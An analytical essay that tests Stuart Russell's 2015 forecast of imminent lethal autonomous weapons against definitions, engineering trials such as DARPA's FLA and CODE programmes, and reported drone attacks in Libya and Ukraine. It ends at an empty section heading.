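# Stuart Russell's 2015 forecast that lethal autonomous weapons were years away

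## What Russell forecast in 2015 and what would count as its coming true

In May 2015 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the leading textbook on artificial intelligence, wrote in the journal *Nature* that deploying lethal autonomous weapons was "feasible within years, not decades". Once activated, these weapons select and attack people without further human intervention. Russell also urged AI researchers to take a position on them, as physicists had on nuclear weapons. States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of arms and whose members decide by consensus.

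*Nature* put his text online on 27 May and printed it the next day, as one of four short comments on the ethics of AI, each by a different author. Six weeks earlier he had testified at the CCW's second informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. In *Report on Activities*, a record of that meeting, the campaigner Wareham (2015) wrote that Russell told the diplomats that AI was advancing rapidly, that states should act soon, and that defining autonomy was "straight-forward".

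### What the comment claimed

Russell's central claim was that deployment was feasible "practically, if not legally". International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to keep civilian harm proportionate to the military gain. Russell was not forecasting machines that could do this. In *Robots in war*, a World Economic Forum essay, Russell (2016) called such judgements considerably harder than "the relatively simple tasks of locating and killing", and probably beyond the robots of the day. A weapon that located and attacked people would therefore make the forecast true even if it often hit the wrong ones.

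Russell expected the weapons soon because their parts already existed. "They just need to be combined," he argued, giving the example of self-driving-car technology turned to "urban search-and-destroy missions". In Live Science's *Killer Robots Need Regulation, Expert Warns*, an interview from the day of publication, he said that separate systems could already sense their surroundings, navigate, plan or make decisions. In a memoir published in 2022, he listed what was available in 2015: quadcopters from 3 centimetres to a metre in size, car software that tracked people and vehicles in video, robots that mapped the insides of buildings, and the missiles and machine guns that remotely piloted drones already carried. According to The New Atlantis (2015), whose correspondent attended the Geneva meeting as a campaigner, Russell told delegates that computers had matched humans at recognising faces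 and a thousand categories of object, and could do it in milliseconds. He also pointed to two programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as signs of where the work was heading.

Much depends on the word "just". Russell considers a weapon easier to make than a self-driving car, because the car must almost never fail, whereas a weapon that works 80% of the time meets military standards and an army that wants better odds can send three. In a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft, the UK Ministry of Defence (2011) wrote that letting a drone fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", but that testing and certifying the software to do so lawfully would be "extremely expensive as well as time consuming". The two positions are closer than they look, because much of that expense comes from the legal standard that Russell's wording leaves out.

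Further ahead, Russell expected "platforms deployed in the millions" that would leave people "utterly defenceless", though he gave no date. He explained more fully in 2016 that this was possible because autonomous weapons are scalable. A few people could acquire and program a million of them, whereas a million Kalashnikovs need a million soldiers and something like a nation-state to support them. He pictured tiny flying robots, each with a one-gram shaped charge (an explosive shaped to focus its blast) that could puncture a skull.

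Russell thought that physical limits on range, speed and payload would constrain these weapons more than any weakness in their AI. The ministry's note supports him on very small machines. In it, the ministry foresaw aircraft of under 25 grams that might serve as anti-personnel devices, and named power supply, rain, wind and dust as their problems. But for larger aircraft picking targets in a crowded city, the ministry saw machine judgement as the obstacle.

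Finally, Russell wrote that within a few years the Geneva talks could either produce a treaty, as earlier talks had produced the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, or leave the status quo in place, which would lead to an arms race. The talks were still informal then, and the Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body that now holds the detailed discussions, did not yet exist. Since talks must either produce a treaty or not, the part of this forecast that could turn out false is that states would enter an arms race without one.

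### Which weapons the definition covers

In his comment, Russell wrote that autonomous weapons "select and engage targets without human intervention" and "become lethal when those targets include humans" (quoted in Griffin, 2015, *Robots will 'become lethal' and leave us 'absolutely defenceless', leading professor warns*). He included armed quadcopters that search a city for enemy combatants and kill them, but not cruise missiles, or drones whose operators make all the targeting decisions. Autonomy in this sense doesn't require self-awareness. Russell compares it to a chess program. A programmer writes the code and presses start, and the program then picks moves in positions nobody has seen before.

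| Weapon | What selects the target | What the target is | Lethal autonomous weapon in Russell's sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | A human, through a video link | People or objects | No |
| Drone with terminal guidance, meaning software that steers it through the last stretch of flight | A human, before the software takes over | People or objects | No |
| Missile-defence gun, such as the US Navy's Phalanx | Software | Mainly missiles | Autonomous, but not lethal |
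| Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition (an explosive drone that waits over an area, then dives on a target) | Software that detects radar signals | Radars | Autonomous; lethal only if the radar's crew counts as part of the target |
| Armed quadcopter searching a city | Software | People | Yes |

Drones with terminal guidance are hard to classify in practice because they fly their last seconds without a pilot, so from outside they look much like the quadcopter. If the software loses the chosen target and locks on to a different one, it has selected a target itself, but only someone with access to the software or its records could tell.

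Several rows of the table describe weapons that armies had owned for years, so one could object that Russell's forecast was already true when he made it. The US Navy first put Phalanx on a ship in 1980. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) quotes the Navy's description of the gun as performing its own search, detection, evaluation, tracking and engagement. At the April 2015 meeting, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that "we already have weapons that can select targets without human intervention". A witness later told a UK parliamentary committee that autonomous weapons "have been in existence and in use for a very long time".

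Russell answers that antimissile systems are "autonomous but not lethal", because they shoot at missiles, not humans. The Pentagon's 2012 directive drew a similar line. As Russell described it in 2016, the directive prohibited the autonomous selection of human targets, even in defence. But the distinction isn't perfect, because Phalanx can also engage threatening aircraft, and newer models were meant to handle helicopters and small gunboats, which usually have people in them. A Harpy that destroys a radar may well kill its operator, too. One can still reply that the software in both cases searches for a metal object or a radio signal, never a person.

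That reply fails for the SGR-1, a stationary sentry gun that South Korea installed along the Demilitarized Zone for testing in 2010. Its heat and motion sensors detected people up to two miles away by day. Human Rights Watch reported that the gun could not fire without a human command, but also cited an engineering journal's claim that it had "an automatic mode, in which it can make the decision". If that claim was correct, a gun that could pick out and shoot people existed five years before Russell wrote, and the objection succeeds on the literal wording of his definition.

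The SGR-1 does not invalidate the forecast, because it stood still and watched a border strip. Russell's quadcopter has to move through a city, search it, and choose among the people it finds there. That capability was new, and it is the fair test of his forecast.

The British delegation said the opposite in Geneva the same week, claiming that lethal autonomous weapons "do not exist and may never exist". Britain could say this because it reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that understand a commander's higher-level intent. Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, told a House of Lords committee that a broad definition includes some existing systems, while the British one seems to cover only some highly sophisticated future AI. Russell has complained that Britain had therefore renounced only weapons that may never exist. His forecast had already come true under the think tank's definition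 when he made it, but it might never come true under the British one.

Delegates also failed to agree on "meaningful human control", the degree of human judgement over an attack that many states say they want to keep. Eighteen states showed interest in the phrase in the opening debate. France found it "too vague", and the United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment".

### Rival estimates

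Russell's memoir sets his forecast beside other people's. Where their original statements survive, they are more guarded than he makes them sound.

Russell recalls that the arms-control community, including Human Rights Watch and a group of 20 Nobel peace laureates, "insisted" that such weapons were 20 to 30 years away. In 2012 Human Rights Watch attributed that range to "some military and robotics experts". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots announced the statement by the laureates, 14 people and six organisations, in May 2014, on the eve of the first CCW meeting. Afri's *Nobel Peace Laureates Call for Preemptive Ban on Autonomous Weapons*, which contains the statement, also attributes the range to some experts, and adds that "others contend it could even be sooner". Still, the range had become conventional, and Griffin's *Independent* article on Russell's comment repeated it in the caption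 to a picture of the Terminator.

The conventional range did not last. By November 2015, Human Rights Watch (2015) was telling governments that AI experts and roboticists expected fully autonomous weapons "within years, not decades". The wording is Russell's, so the statement is better evidence of his influence than of independent agreement.

The shortest estimate, "18 months, tops", deserves little weight because it came from robotics colleagues whom Russell does not name, and he reported it seven years later.

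Russell also cites the UK Ministry of Defence as saying that some autonomy was "probably achievable now" in some scenarios, which in 2016 he described as aerial and naval ones. In its 2011 note, the ministry limited this remark to "easily distinguished targets in low clutter environments" and said that such autonomy was unlikely to help much in cluttered cities and coastal waters. Russell's quadcopter operates in cities, so the ministry was less optimistic about his own example than he implies. But other forecasts in the note are close to his timetable. The ministry expected automatic recognition of difficult objects, such as one individual in a crowd, to become achievable by 2020. It also reported a rough consensus that the kind of artificial intelligence probably needed for legal judgements was more than 5 and less than 15 years away, or between 2016 and 2026.

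The longest estimate dates from November 2017. Russell had shown CCW delegates a short film about swarms of tiny killer quadcopters. According to Russell, the only source for the exchange, Russia's ambassador answered angrily that "such weapons cannot exist for another 25 or 30 years". The ambassador was presumably reacting to the film, and a mass-produced swarm is much harder to build than one working quadcopter.

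So the forecasts differ partly because people were answering different questions. Anyone asking when a drone could find and hit a person should give an earlier date than someone asking when a machine could weigh proportionality. But the campaigners' figure does conflict with Russell's forecast, because Human Rights Watch defined fully autonomous weapons in almost the same words as he did, and 20 to 30 years from 2012 means 2032 at the earliest.

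### Five tests for the later evidence

"Years, not decades" doesn't specify a date. A strict reader would give Russell ten years, until May 2025, and a lenient one would allow anything under twenty. On either reading, a working weapon in the mid-2020s would favour him over the campaigners' experts. Russell also gave no probability, so nobody can say how surprised he should be if the forecast failed.

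The forecast also doesn't cover whether such weapons would be used. A government may be able to build a weapon and decline even to test it. The UK Ministry of Defence disclosed that trials of Taranis, an experimental combat drone, covered the automatic detection of targets but not their autonomous selection or engagement, because ministry policy forbade that. Russell's later statements are also mostly about feasibility. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Lethal autonomous drones* (2019) quotes him as calling a small, improvised armed autonomous drone "something that a competent group could produce".

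Russell told a House of Lords hearing that most people in AI were surprised by how slowly the weapons had arrived (Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He attributed this to governments' caution about the law of war and the best researchers' refusal to work on the weapons. Both explanations are plausible, but they could excuse the forecast almost whatever happened. The absence of attacks therefore can't show whether the weapons were feasible, and a claim that they were needs positive evidence.

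Five tests keep these matters apart:

1. Feasible: a weapon exists that can move through a cluttered area, find people, select among them and strike, with no human input after activation. A convincing trial is enough.
2. Used once: in at least one real attack, software selected the human target.
3. Documented: outsiders can check that software made the selection, from logs, recovered electronics or a credible admission by the user. A manufacturer's brochure shows what a weapon might do, not what it did on a given day.
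4. Routine: ordinary units use such weapons repeatedly, as a normal way of fighting.
5. Used at mass scale: a small group launches them in very large numbers without a pilot for each. Russell spoke in 2023 of tens of thousands, or conceivably millions.

Documentation will be the hardest to obtain. Two drones that leave identical wrecks may have been running quite different software. In 2015 Russell told the Geneva meeting that it should be possible to tell from a weapon's hardware or software whether it allowed meaningful human control. By 2023 he thought it would be "really difficult" to stop an owner from reprogramming piloted drones after inspectors left, unless a treaty required a physical gap between the onboard computer and the firing circuit.

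Russell's central sentence requires only that lethal autonomous weapons become feasible. The endpoint he envisioned requires their use on a mass scale. Heavy use of piloted drones in small numbers would not count against it, because he told the Lords that human pilots would remain more effective at small scale for the foreseeable future. Testing his arms-race claim requires evidence of what states did while they had no treaty. His claim about physics depends on why weapons fall short. Flat batteries and small payloads would support it, while software that misidentifies objects would count against it.

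## Engineering trials: could the existing parts be combined?

Russell's *Nature* comment listed seven components that AI and robotics could already supply. The table below shows what each one does and how developed it was. Most of the third column comes from Russell's memoir, and most of the fourth comes from problems that engineers were still working on in later years.

| Component | What it does | Shown by 2015 | Still missing |
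|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Carries the sensors, computer and weapon | Quadcopters of many sizes; large armed drones | Sensors and computers light enough for a small, fast drone |
| Perception | Turns camera images into objects and positions | Car software that tracked people and vehicles | The same from a fast drone in changing light |
| Motor control | Turns an intended movement into motor commands | Quadcopters that caught balls and flew sideways through slots | The same outside a laboratory |
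| Navigation | Gets the machine to a place, around obstacles | Flight with GPS or a remote pilot | Fast flight with neither |
| Mapping | Records the surroundings as the machine explores | Robots that mapped a neighbourhood or a building | The same on a small aircraft at speed |
| Tactical decisions | Chooses the next action | Software that played video games | The same in the physical world |
| Long-term planning | Divides a mission into stages and revises them | Missions that humans programmed in advance | Revision by aircraft out of contact with their operators |

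Each part existed somewhere in 2015, as Russell claimed, but rarely on a small aircraft flying by itself. At the first autonomous drone race, in South Korea in 2016, the top speed was 0.6 metres a second, slower than a walk, according to *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026). Agile flight in laboratories often relied on motion capture, in which cameras around the room measure the drone's position almost perfectly. Even the first autonomous racers to approach expert human speed needed motion capture, according to *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023).

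### What the two DARPA programmes showed

Both DARPA programmes that Russell pointed to in 2015 tried to combine several of these parts. Fast Lightweight Autonomy (FLA), which ran from 2015 to 2018, aimed for a quadcopter that could fit through a window and fly through cluttered places at up to 20 metres a second, with no pilot, GPS or radio link.

*Threading the Needle* (Norton and Yanco, 2025) gives the results of four tests in which three teams flew drones on the same courses. Before take-off, each drone received the direction and distance of a goal and pictures of the object there, either a red barrel or a vehicle. It then had to find its own way around the obstacles.

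| Test | Course | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that also returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | Mock warehouse | 71 of 120 (59%) | Not required |
| November 2016 | Open ground and trees | 39 of 136 (29%) | 19 (14%) |
| January 2017 | Trees and man-made structures | 91 of 253 (36%) | 38 (15%) |
| May 2017 | Scrub, tarmac, a building's interior and back | 49 of 303 (16%) | 23 (8%) |

The percentages fell because the courses got harder. The third column is the relevant one because a weapon doesn't need to come back. Over all four tests, the drones reached the goal in 250 of 812 runs, or 31%. The standard was generous, since a drone only had to come within about 12 metres of the object. One drone did reach 20 metres a second in January 2017.

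*Smart Quadcopters Find their Way without Human Help or GPS* (2017), DARPA's own account of the May 2017 test, is more positive. It reports that at least one team completed the mission in every morning and afternoon session. That is compatible with an 8% success rate because the teams made hundreds of attempts. DARPA also described drones that hovered as if lost, flew off in the wrong direction or hit trees, and said that a safety pilot sometimes had to take over by radio.

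A year later the drones were smaller and could do more. In a mock town in Georgia, a University of Pennsylvania quadcopter flew through a second-storey window with inches to spare, searched a hallway for open rooms, went down a stairwell and left through a door. Another, from MIT and the Draper Laboratory, used neural networks to recognise parked cars and mark them on a map. DARPA's *Faster, Lighter, Smarter* (2018) gives no success rates for these flights. It describes the drones as scouts and does not mention weapons.

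The other programme, CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), worked on teams of larger aircraft. Most military drones of the time needed a dedicated pilot and a sensor operator, and DARPA wanted one person to command six or more. In DARPA's *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (2015), published four months before Russell's comment, the programme manager compared the aircraft to wolves hunting in packs. The aircraft would recommend actions for a human supervisor to approve or reject.

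The later tests, held over three weeks at Yuma, Arizona, in 2018, went further. Up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones stood in for strike aircraft. After a human commander gave them objectives, they searched for and engaged targets, including some that appeared unexpectedly, behind simulated air defences and with GPS and communications cut off. According to DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018), they carried on "without live human direction" when they lost contact.

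For the final demonstration, in February 2019, the team flew four runs with six real aircraft and up to 14 virtual ones. When DARPA (2019) announced the programme's handover to the Navy, it explained that the targets were virtual and that the real aircraft had about a tenth of the speed and performance of those due to receive the software. Neither account mentions a live weapon or reports how often the software chose the wrong target.

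Neither programme combined all of Russell's parts in one machine. CODE came closer than FLA to what he feared, because its aircraft could engage targets that their commander had never seen. But the targets in the final runs were virtual, so the aircraft did not have to recognise them in real camera images, and the runs tested teamwork and planning far more than perception. FLA's drones could navigate around real trees and walls, but a human had chosen their target, a barrel.

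### Faster drones and unfamiliar courses

Later experiments closed some of the gaps. In May 2022 a team led by Zhejiang University reported flying ten drones through a bamboo forest. ScienceAlert described the drones swerving between branches and bushes as they worked out their own path.

In the same year, Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich, raced three human champions around an indoor track with seven gates and won 15 of the 25 races. It relied on its own sensors while racing, but Kaufmann and colleagues had first used motion capture on the track to correct its training. Eight of its ten losses came from collisions. It could also fail after changes in lighting, which human pilots handle easily.

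In *On Your Own* (2025), another autonomous racer outperformed professionals in an arena with such measuring equipment, but was only "competitive" with a champion in an arena without it.

The organisers of a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 banned outside help and allowed each drone only one camera and motion sensors. A drone from Delft University of Technology beat three human world champions in a knockout contest and reached 100 kilometres an hour, more than 40 times the top speed of 2016. The drone was less reliable at higher speeds. Its fastest controller finished the course in 16.56 seconds, while the most reliable took about 23 seconds and completed 88.4% of its 43 flights. *Science Robotics* published the work in October 2026, as DeGeurin reported in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (2026).

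Humans can still win. At the next championship, in January 2026, the pilot Minchan Kim beat a different team's drone five races to four after the drone clipped a gate in the last race, according to DroneDJ's *Humans vs. AI drones* (2026).

Racing is also easier than searching a city because Swift and the Delft drone both carried a map of the gates. The AI Grand Prix, a competition founded by the defence company Anduril, did not tell teams exactly where the gates would be. Some 3,000 teams entered and 15 reached the semi-final in California. There, as Brejlová reported in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, one drone flew at full speed straight into the first gate. The Czech team came ninth with a drone that found one gate at a time, so slowly that the team's chief executive compared it to a robot vacuum cleaner.

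### What game-playing AI contributed

Russell's example of a search-and-destroy mission combined self-driving-car technology with DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games from the screen image and the score. It learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and coming to favour those that raised its score. Russell credited DQN with humanlike tactical control. But the famous successes of this method were mostly in simulations and board games, where, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, software can train in an exact copy of the test conditions.

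Reinforcement learning did prove useful for teaching drones to fly. Swift and the Delft drone both learned this way, with newer algorithms than DQN's, but they learned very little about tactics. Swift did not take its opponent into account and flew just as hard whether it was ahead or behind. The Delft drone came third in a race among four autonomous drones because it had no way to avoid the others.

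The FLA drones used ordinary object recognition to find cars, and the racing drones used it to find gates. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, likewise attributes Russia's progress with military drones to narrow machine-learning functions built into them rather than to a breakthrough in frontier AI. So the self-driving car was the more relevant part of Russell's example, because a drone that only has to find a target and fly into it needs few tactics.

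### Cheap onboard computers

To run recognition software on board, a small drone needs a computer it can lift and power. FLA limited its teams to 20 watts for computing, and in 2018 the Pennsylvania team had to design its own single-board computer because the earlier ones were too heavy for its new drone. By 2025 the organisers in Abu Dhabi could supply every team with a drone carrying an Nvidia Jetson Orin NX, a small commercial computer with a graphics processor, which suits neural networks.

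Vision used most of that extra power. The Delft network that steered the drone had only three layers of 64 artificial neurons and ran on the ordinary flight controller, while the camera sent its images to the Orin.

These computers are cheap and easy to buy. In December 2024 Nvidia halved the price of its entry-level Orin developer kit to $249. At that price, computers for Russell's million drones would cost about $250 million, which many governments but very few small groups could afford. Export controls haven't kept such hardware out of weapons. Bondar counted 705 AI-related components recovered from Russian uncrewed systems, most of them commercial-grade electronics, and found that American firms had supplied 57% of the processors. Ukrainian investigators have found a Jetson Orin in the wreckage of one Russian drone.

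### Is 80% reliability enough?

Russell's argument that a weapon is easier to build than a self-driving car depends on what happens in the other 20% of cases. He doesn't say which military standards he has in mind or what counts as a failure.

Suppose first that a failed drone only crashes or finds nothing. If each of three drones has an 80% chance of success and their failures are independent, at least one will succeed 99.2% of the time. Russell has a good point here, because an army can accept the loss of a drone but a car company can't accept the death of a passenger. Independence is doubtful, though, because three drones with the same software may all fail for the same reason, such as a change in the light. An 80% success rate was also hard to reach at first. At the 16% success rate of FLA's last test, at least one of three independent drones would reach the goal only 41% of the time.

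If a failed drone strikes the wrong person, sending three drones instead of one raises the chance of at least one such strike from 20% to 49%. Extra drones can't make up for software that fails to make the legally required distinction between civilians and combatants. Russell doubts that AI was good enough at this in 2015, but thinks it has improved since.

His argument therefore holds for the weapon he forecast, which didn't have to be lawful. It also means that an army indifferent to civilian deaths has an easier engineering problem, and could have a usable weapon years before an army that intends to obey the law.

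### What trials leave open

None of these experiments fully passes the first of the five tests, which requires a machine to find people in a cluttered area, select among them and strike. The drones looked for barrels, cars and gates, and the closest any came to an attack was partly simulated. Still, by 2018 a quadcopter weighing about five pounds could enter an unfamiliar building and search it without help, and another could recognise objects in a street. Software that recognised people already existed. The remaining work was to combine these abilities on one aircraft, make them reliable and add a weapon, which is strong evidence that Russell was right to speak of years. But the 2017 results show that his word "just" understated the work involved.

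A government could have run the complete trial in secret, so the lack of a public one doesn't prove that nobody has built the weapon. A successful trial wouldn't prove that anyone had used the weapon, and it would reveal little about how the weapon would perform in war. Unlike racing gates, which are fixed and easy to see, soldiers hide, put up nets, jam signals and shoot back.

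## Reports from combat: have such weapons been used, and on what scale?

Journalists, officials and a UN panel have described three attacks in which drones may have chosen their own targets and killed people: one in Libya in 2020, one in eastern Ukraine in about 2024, and one in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. In each case, it is hard to establish what the software did in the last seconds before an explosion.

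### The Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020

The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter the size of a dinner plate. It can fly at 90 miles an hour and carries 3 pounds of explosive, enough to destroy a vehicle. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo there, found that Turkey had sent the weapon to the Government of National Accord, the UN-backed administration in Tripoli. That government was at war with the forces of Khalifa Haftar, who controlled the east.

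The Panel reported that "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", including the Kargu-2, "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. It said the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

These sentences don't establish that any drone attacked autonomously. The "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or an ordinary piloted drone carried out any particular attack, and an operator can fly a drone by hand even if it was programmed to attack without a data link. In describing the attacks, the Panel cited no flight log or recovered software that would settle the matter, and it gave no date for them except that they came after the offensive that began on 27 March 2020.

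The Panel also did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) said it was unclear whether anyone had died, but that the Panel had implied it. James Vincent of The Verge took the Panel's phrase "significant casualties" to mean casualties among Haftar's forces, in an analysis that Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a Red Cross teaching case. In the Panel's original paragraph, the phrase more naturally refers to those forces' Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems.

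STM, the state-owned company that makes the Kargu-2, denied the story. It said the drone's missions were "fully performed by the operator", according to the ICRC's *Loitering munitions legal rules for autonomy in weapon systems* (2023). STM's chief executive told reporters that firing required "a manual operator pressing a button", The EurAsian Times reported. Yet before the UN report appeared, STM had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" and listed a person among the targets the drone's machine-learning software could handle.

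The most specific denial came from anonymous Turkish military sources in Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021). They confirmed that the Kargu-2 had flown in Libya several times, but said it flew itself only as far as the target area, where operators on the ground decided whether to strike. The sources had an obvious interest in saying so, but their account is plausible, partly because the Tripoli side was successfully jamming Haftar's drones and so may have had less need to fly its own without a link to an operator.

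Outside experts disagreed about what the Panel meant. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, thought its report "heavily implies" that machine learning picked the targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London replied that the Kargu-2 could work that way, "but we don't necessarily know if it was" doing so. He added that howitzers and rockets were fired in the same battle, which makes it hard to attribute any casualty to a drone. The analyst Ulrike Franke, quoted by Middle East Eye, thought the only new thing was that the UN had called a loitering munition a lethal autonomous weapon.

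Russell was less cautious. In his 2022 memoir, which Issues in Science and Technology published as *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, he cited the UN report as evidence that Kargus had "autonomously" hunted down retreating fighters. Russell added the word "autonomously" himself, and he left out the piloted drones that the Panel had named as the alternative. The Libyan case supports only his claim about feasibility, and does so weakly, by showing that an army had by 2020 fielded a drone whose maker advertised it as able to recognise and attack a person.

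### The "Terminator mode" test, about 2024

On 10 June 2026 New Scientist published *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who spoke at a Ukrainian embassy press event. He described a single test in which Ukrainian forces switched ten quadcopters to a "Terminator mode" and sent them to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar to find and attack whatever was there.

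Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) repeats his explanation that in this mode the operators had "no connection to the drone at all" and received no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. If he is right, the drones were lethal autonomous weapons in Russell's sense, because humans chose the area and the moment of launch but software chose the targets, including people.

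But the evidence is thin. Kokhanovskyy wasn't at the test, and the drones recorded nothing. Soldiers later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". This was one of the most heavily contested stretches of the front, so artillery or a piloted drone might have killed the soldiers whose bodies they saw. The inspection also couldn't show whether the software had aimed at the soldiers who were hit or at a truck they were standing beside.

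The date is also vague, as Kokhanovskyy spoke of a test two years earlier and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places it "around mid-2024". The journal adds that the test, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat, but this leaves out the earlier reported use in Libya.

A credible admission by whoever used the weapon would count as documentation. Kokhanovskyy's account comes close, because he was describing something that Ukraine's own rules forbid and that reflects badly on its army legally. But he is a supplier, and a story about drones that kill everything they see is also a kind of advertisement. A statement from the unit that launched the drones would be much stronger evidence.

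At face value, the result was also modest. Ten drones hit perhaps three targets, well short of the 80% success rate that Russell thought armies would accept, although several drones may have dived on the same truck. One academic who spoke to New Scientist concluded that the test must have shown drones fight better with a human in the loop. Either that or the legal ban would explain why the test was not repeated.

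The drones also had an easier problem to solve than Russell's quadcopter, which picks out enemy combatants in a city. They could attack everyone in a strip of front line because their designers had assumed that anyone there was an enemy.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

The third attack left far more evidence. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap drone that looks like a model aeroplane, flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Kramer (2026) reconstructed the attack in the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, using interviews with Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage.

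According to these witnesses, Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to that particular station. Once there, it was to choose its exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks. The investigators gave several reasons for thinking that no pilot was involved:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas through which a pilot could have steered them.
- About six drones flew together, and none of them transmitted a radio signal.
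- Each carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer.
- The Russians had not encrypted the computer's contents. Investigators found pictures of the terrain, which the drone could compare with what its camera saw in order to stay on course.
- They also found code that, they said, revealed which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack, such as propane tanks.

The missing antennas are good evidence that no pilot was flying the drone, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates would lack them too. So the claim that software chose the target depends mainly on the code, and the Times relied on Ukrainian officials, who are a party to the war, for its account of that code. Its reporters did see for themselves two similar drones that had failed to explode, and they photographed the computers inside, which Nvidia confirmed were Jetson Orins. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by the Russian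 exile news site, points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article.

The people Kramer interviewed described the weapon differently. The city's air-defence commander told him that "machines are making decisions to strike". Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert in Kharkiv, called it "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Both descriptions can be true, since Russell's chess program is also preprogrammed but still chooses its own moves.

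It is more doubtful whether the drone was *lethal* in Russell's sense, because it was apparently targeting a tank of gas, not a person. The Insider reported that it killed three people because it failed to get round a building next to the station. It belongs in the same category as the Harpy, which targets radars.

The best-documented attack fits Russell's definition poorly, and the closest fit is known only from one man's account of a trial he didn't see. No reported case yet passes both the second and third tests, with a human target and evidence that outsiders can check.

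The Zaporizhzhia case still matters for the forecast. Retraining recognition software to look for people instead of tanks is a small change, since it learns both categories from labelled pictures. The drone also operated in a city, as Russell had predicted. It failed at navigation, while its battery and explosive charge worked well enough. This counts a little against his view that physical limits would hold these weapons back more than shortcomings in AI.

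### Millions of drones, nearly all with pilots

Russell's memoir describes what he thought autonomous weapons would eventually become. A quadcopter "smaller than a tin of shoe polish" could kill a person at close range with three grams of explosive, and a shipping container could hold a million such quadcopters. He called the result "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction".

Attack drones are now used in large numbers, but mostly without autonomy. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, of the kind a pilot flies using video goggles. In the same year, the software company Auterion agreed to supply Ukraine with 33,000 terminal-guidance kits. That is less than 1% of the number of drones in the planned purchase, though it counts only one supplier.

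Terminal guidance has been spreading on both sides since 2023, when Russia introduced machine vision on its Lancet-3 loitering munition. Ukraine demonstrated drones with similar software in March 2024, and Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone with a homing system, in May 2025. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* traces these dates and concludes that AI has not yet revolutionized the battlefield.

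By January 2026 some drones were completing the last seconds of an attack by themselves, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026). Meduza reported that August that the Russian and Ukrainian armies still used machine vision at scale only for terminal guidance.

Armies have strong reasons to want drones that find their own targets. A jammer can cut the radio link between pilot and drone, and terminal guidance helps only if the pilot gets the drone close enough to lock on before the link fails. Pilots have also become prime targets, as Kramer notes. An autonomous drone needs neither a link nor a pilot within reach of the enemy. But many drones now avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which no jammer can block and which keeps a human in control to the end.

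Ukraine's rules also limit its use of such weapons. Tom's Hardware reported that the country bans its drones from selecting human targets without a person in the final stage, though officials at the June press event said the government was discussing with defence companies how to relax the ban. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, told the Times that the country is also testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

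Russia comes closest to using autonomous weapons routinely. Ukrainian officials say it has been testing autonomous drones on Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, sending them in waves at petrol stations and military recruitment centres. These are still trials against buildings and equipment, and the known groups are tiny. Ten drones flew in the Terminator test and about six in the group that attacked the petrol station, whereas Russell told the House of Lords in 2023 to expect tens of thousands.

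The weapons also differ from the ones he pictured. The Kargu-2 carries roughly 450 times as much explosive as his shoe-polish tin, because armies want to destroy vehicles and dugouts as well as kill individuals. A drone that attacks everything it sees is also not "selective". Russell feared a swarm that could kill every male between 12 and 60 in a city, or every member of an ethnic group. Such a swarm would need software that sorts people, and none of the three cases provides evidence of it.

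### Nets, jammers and interceptors

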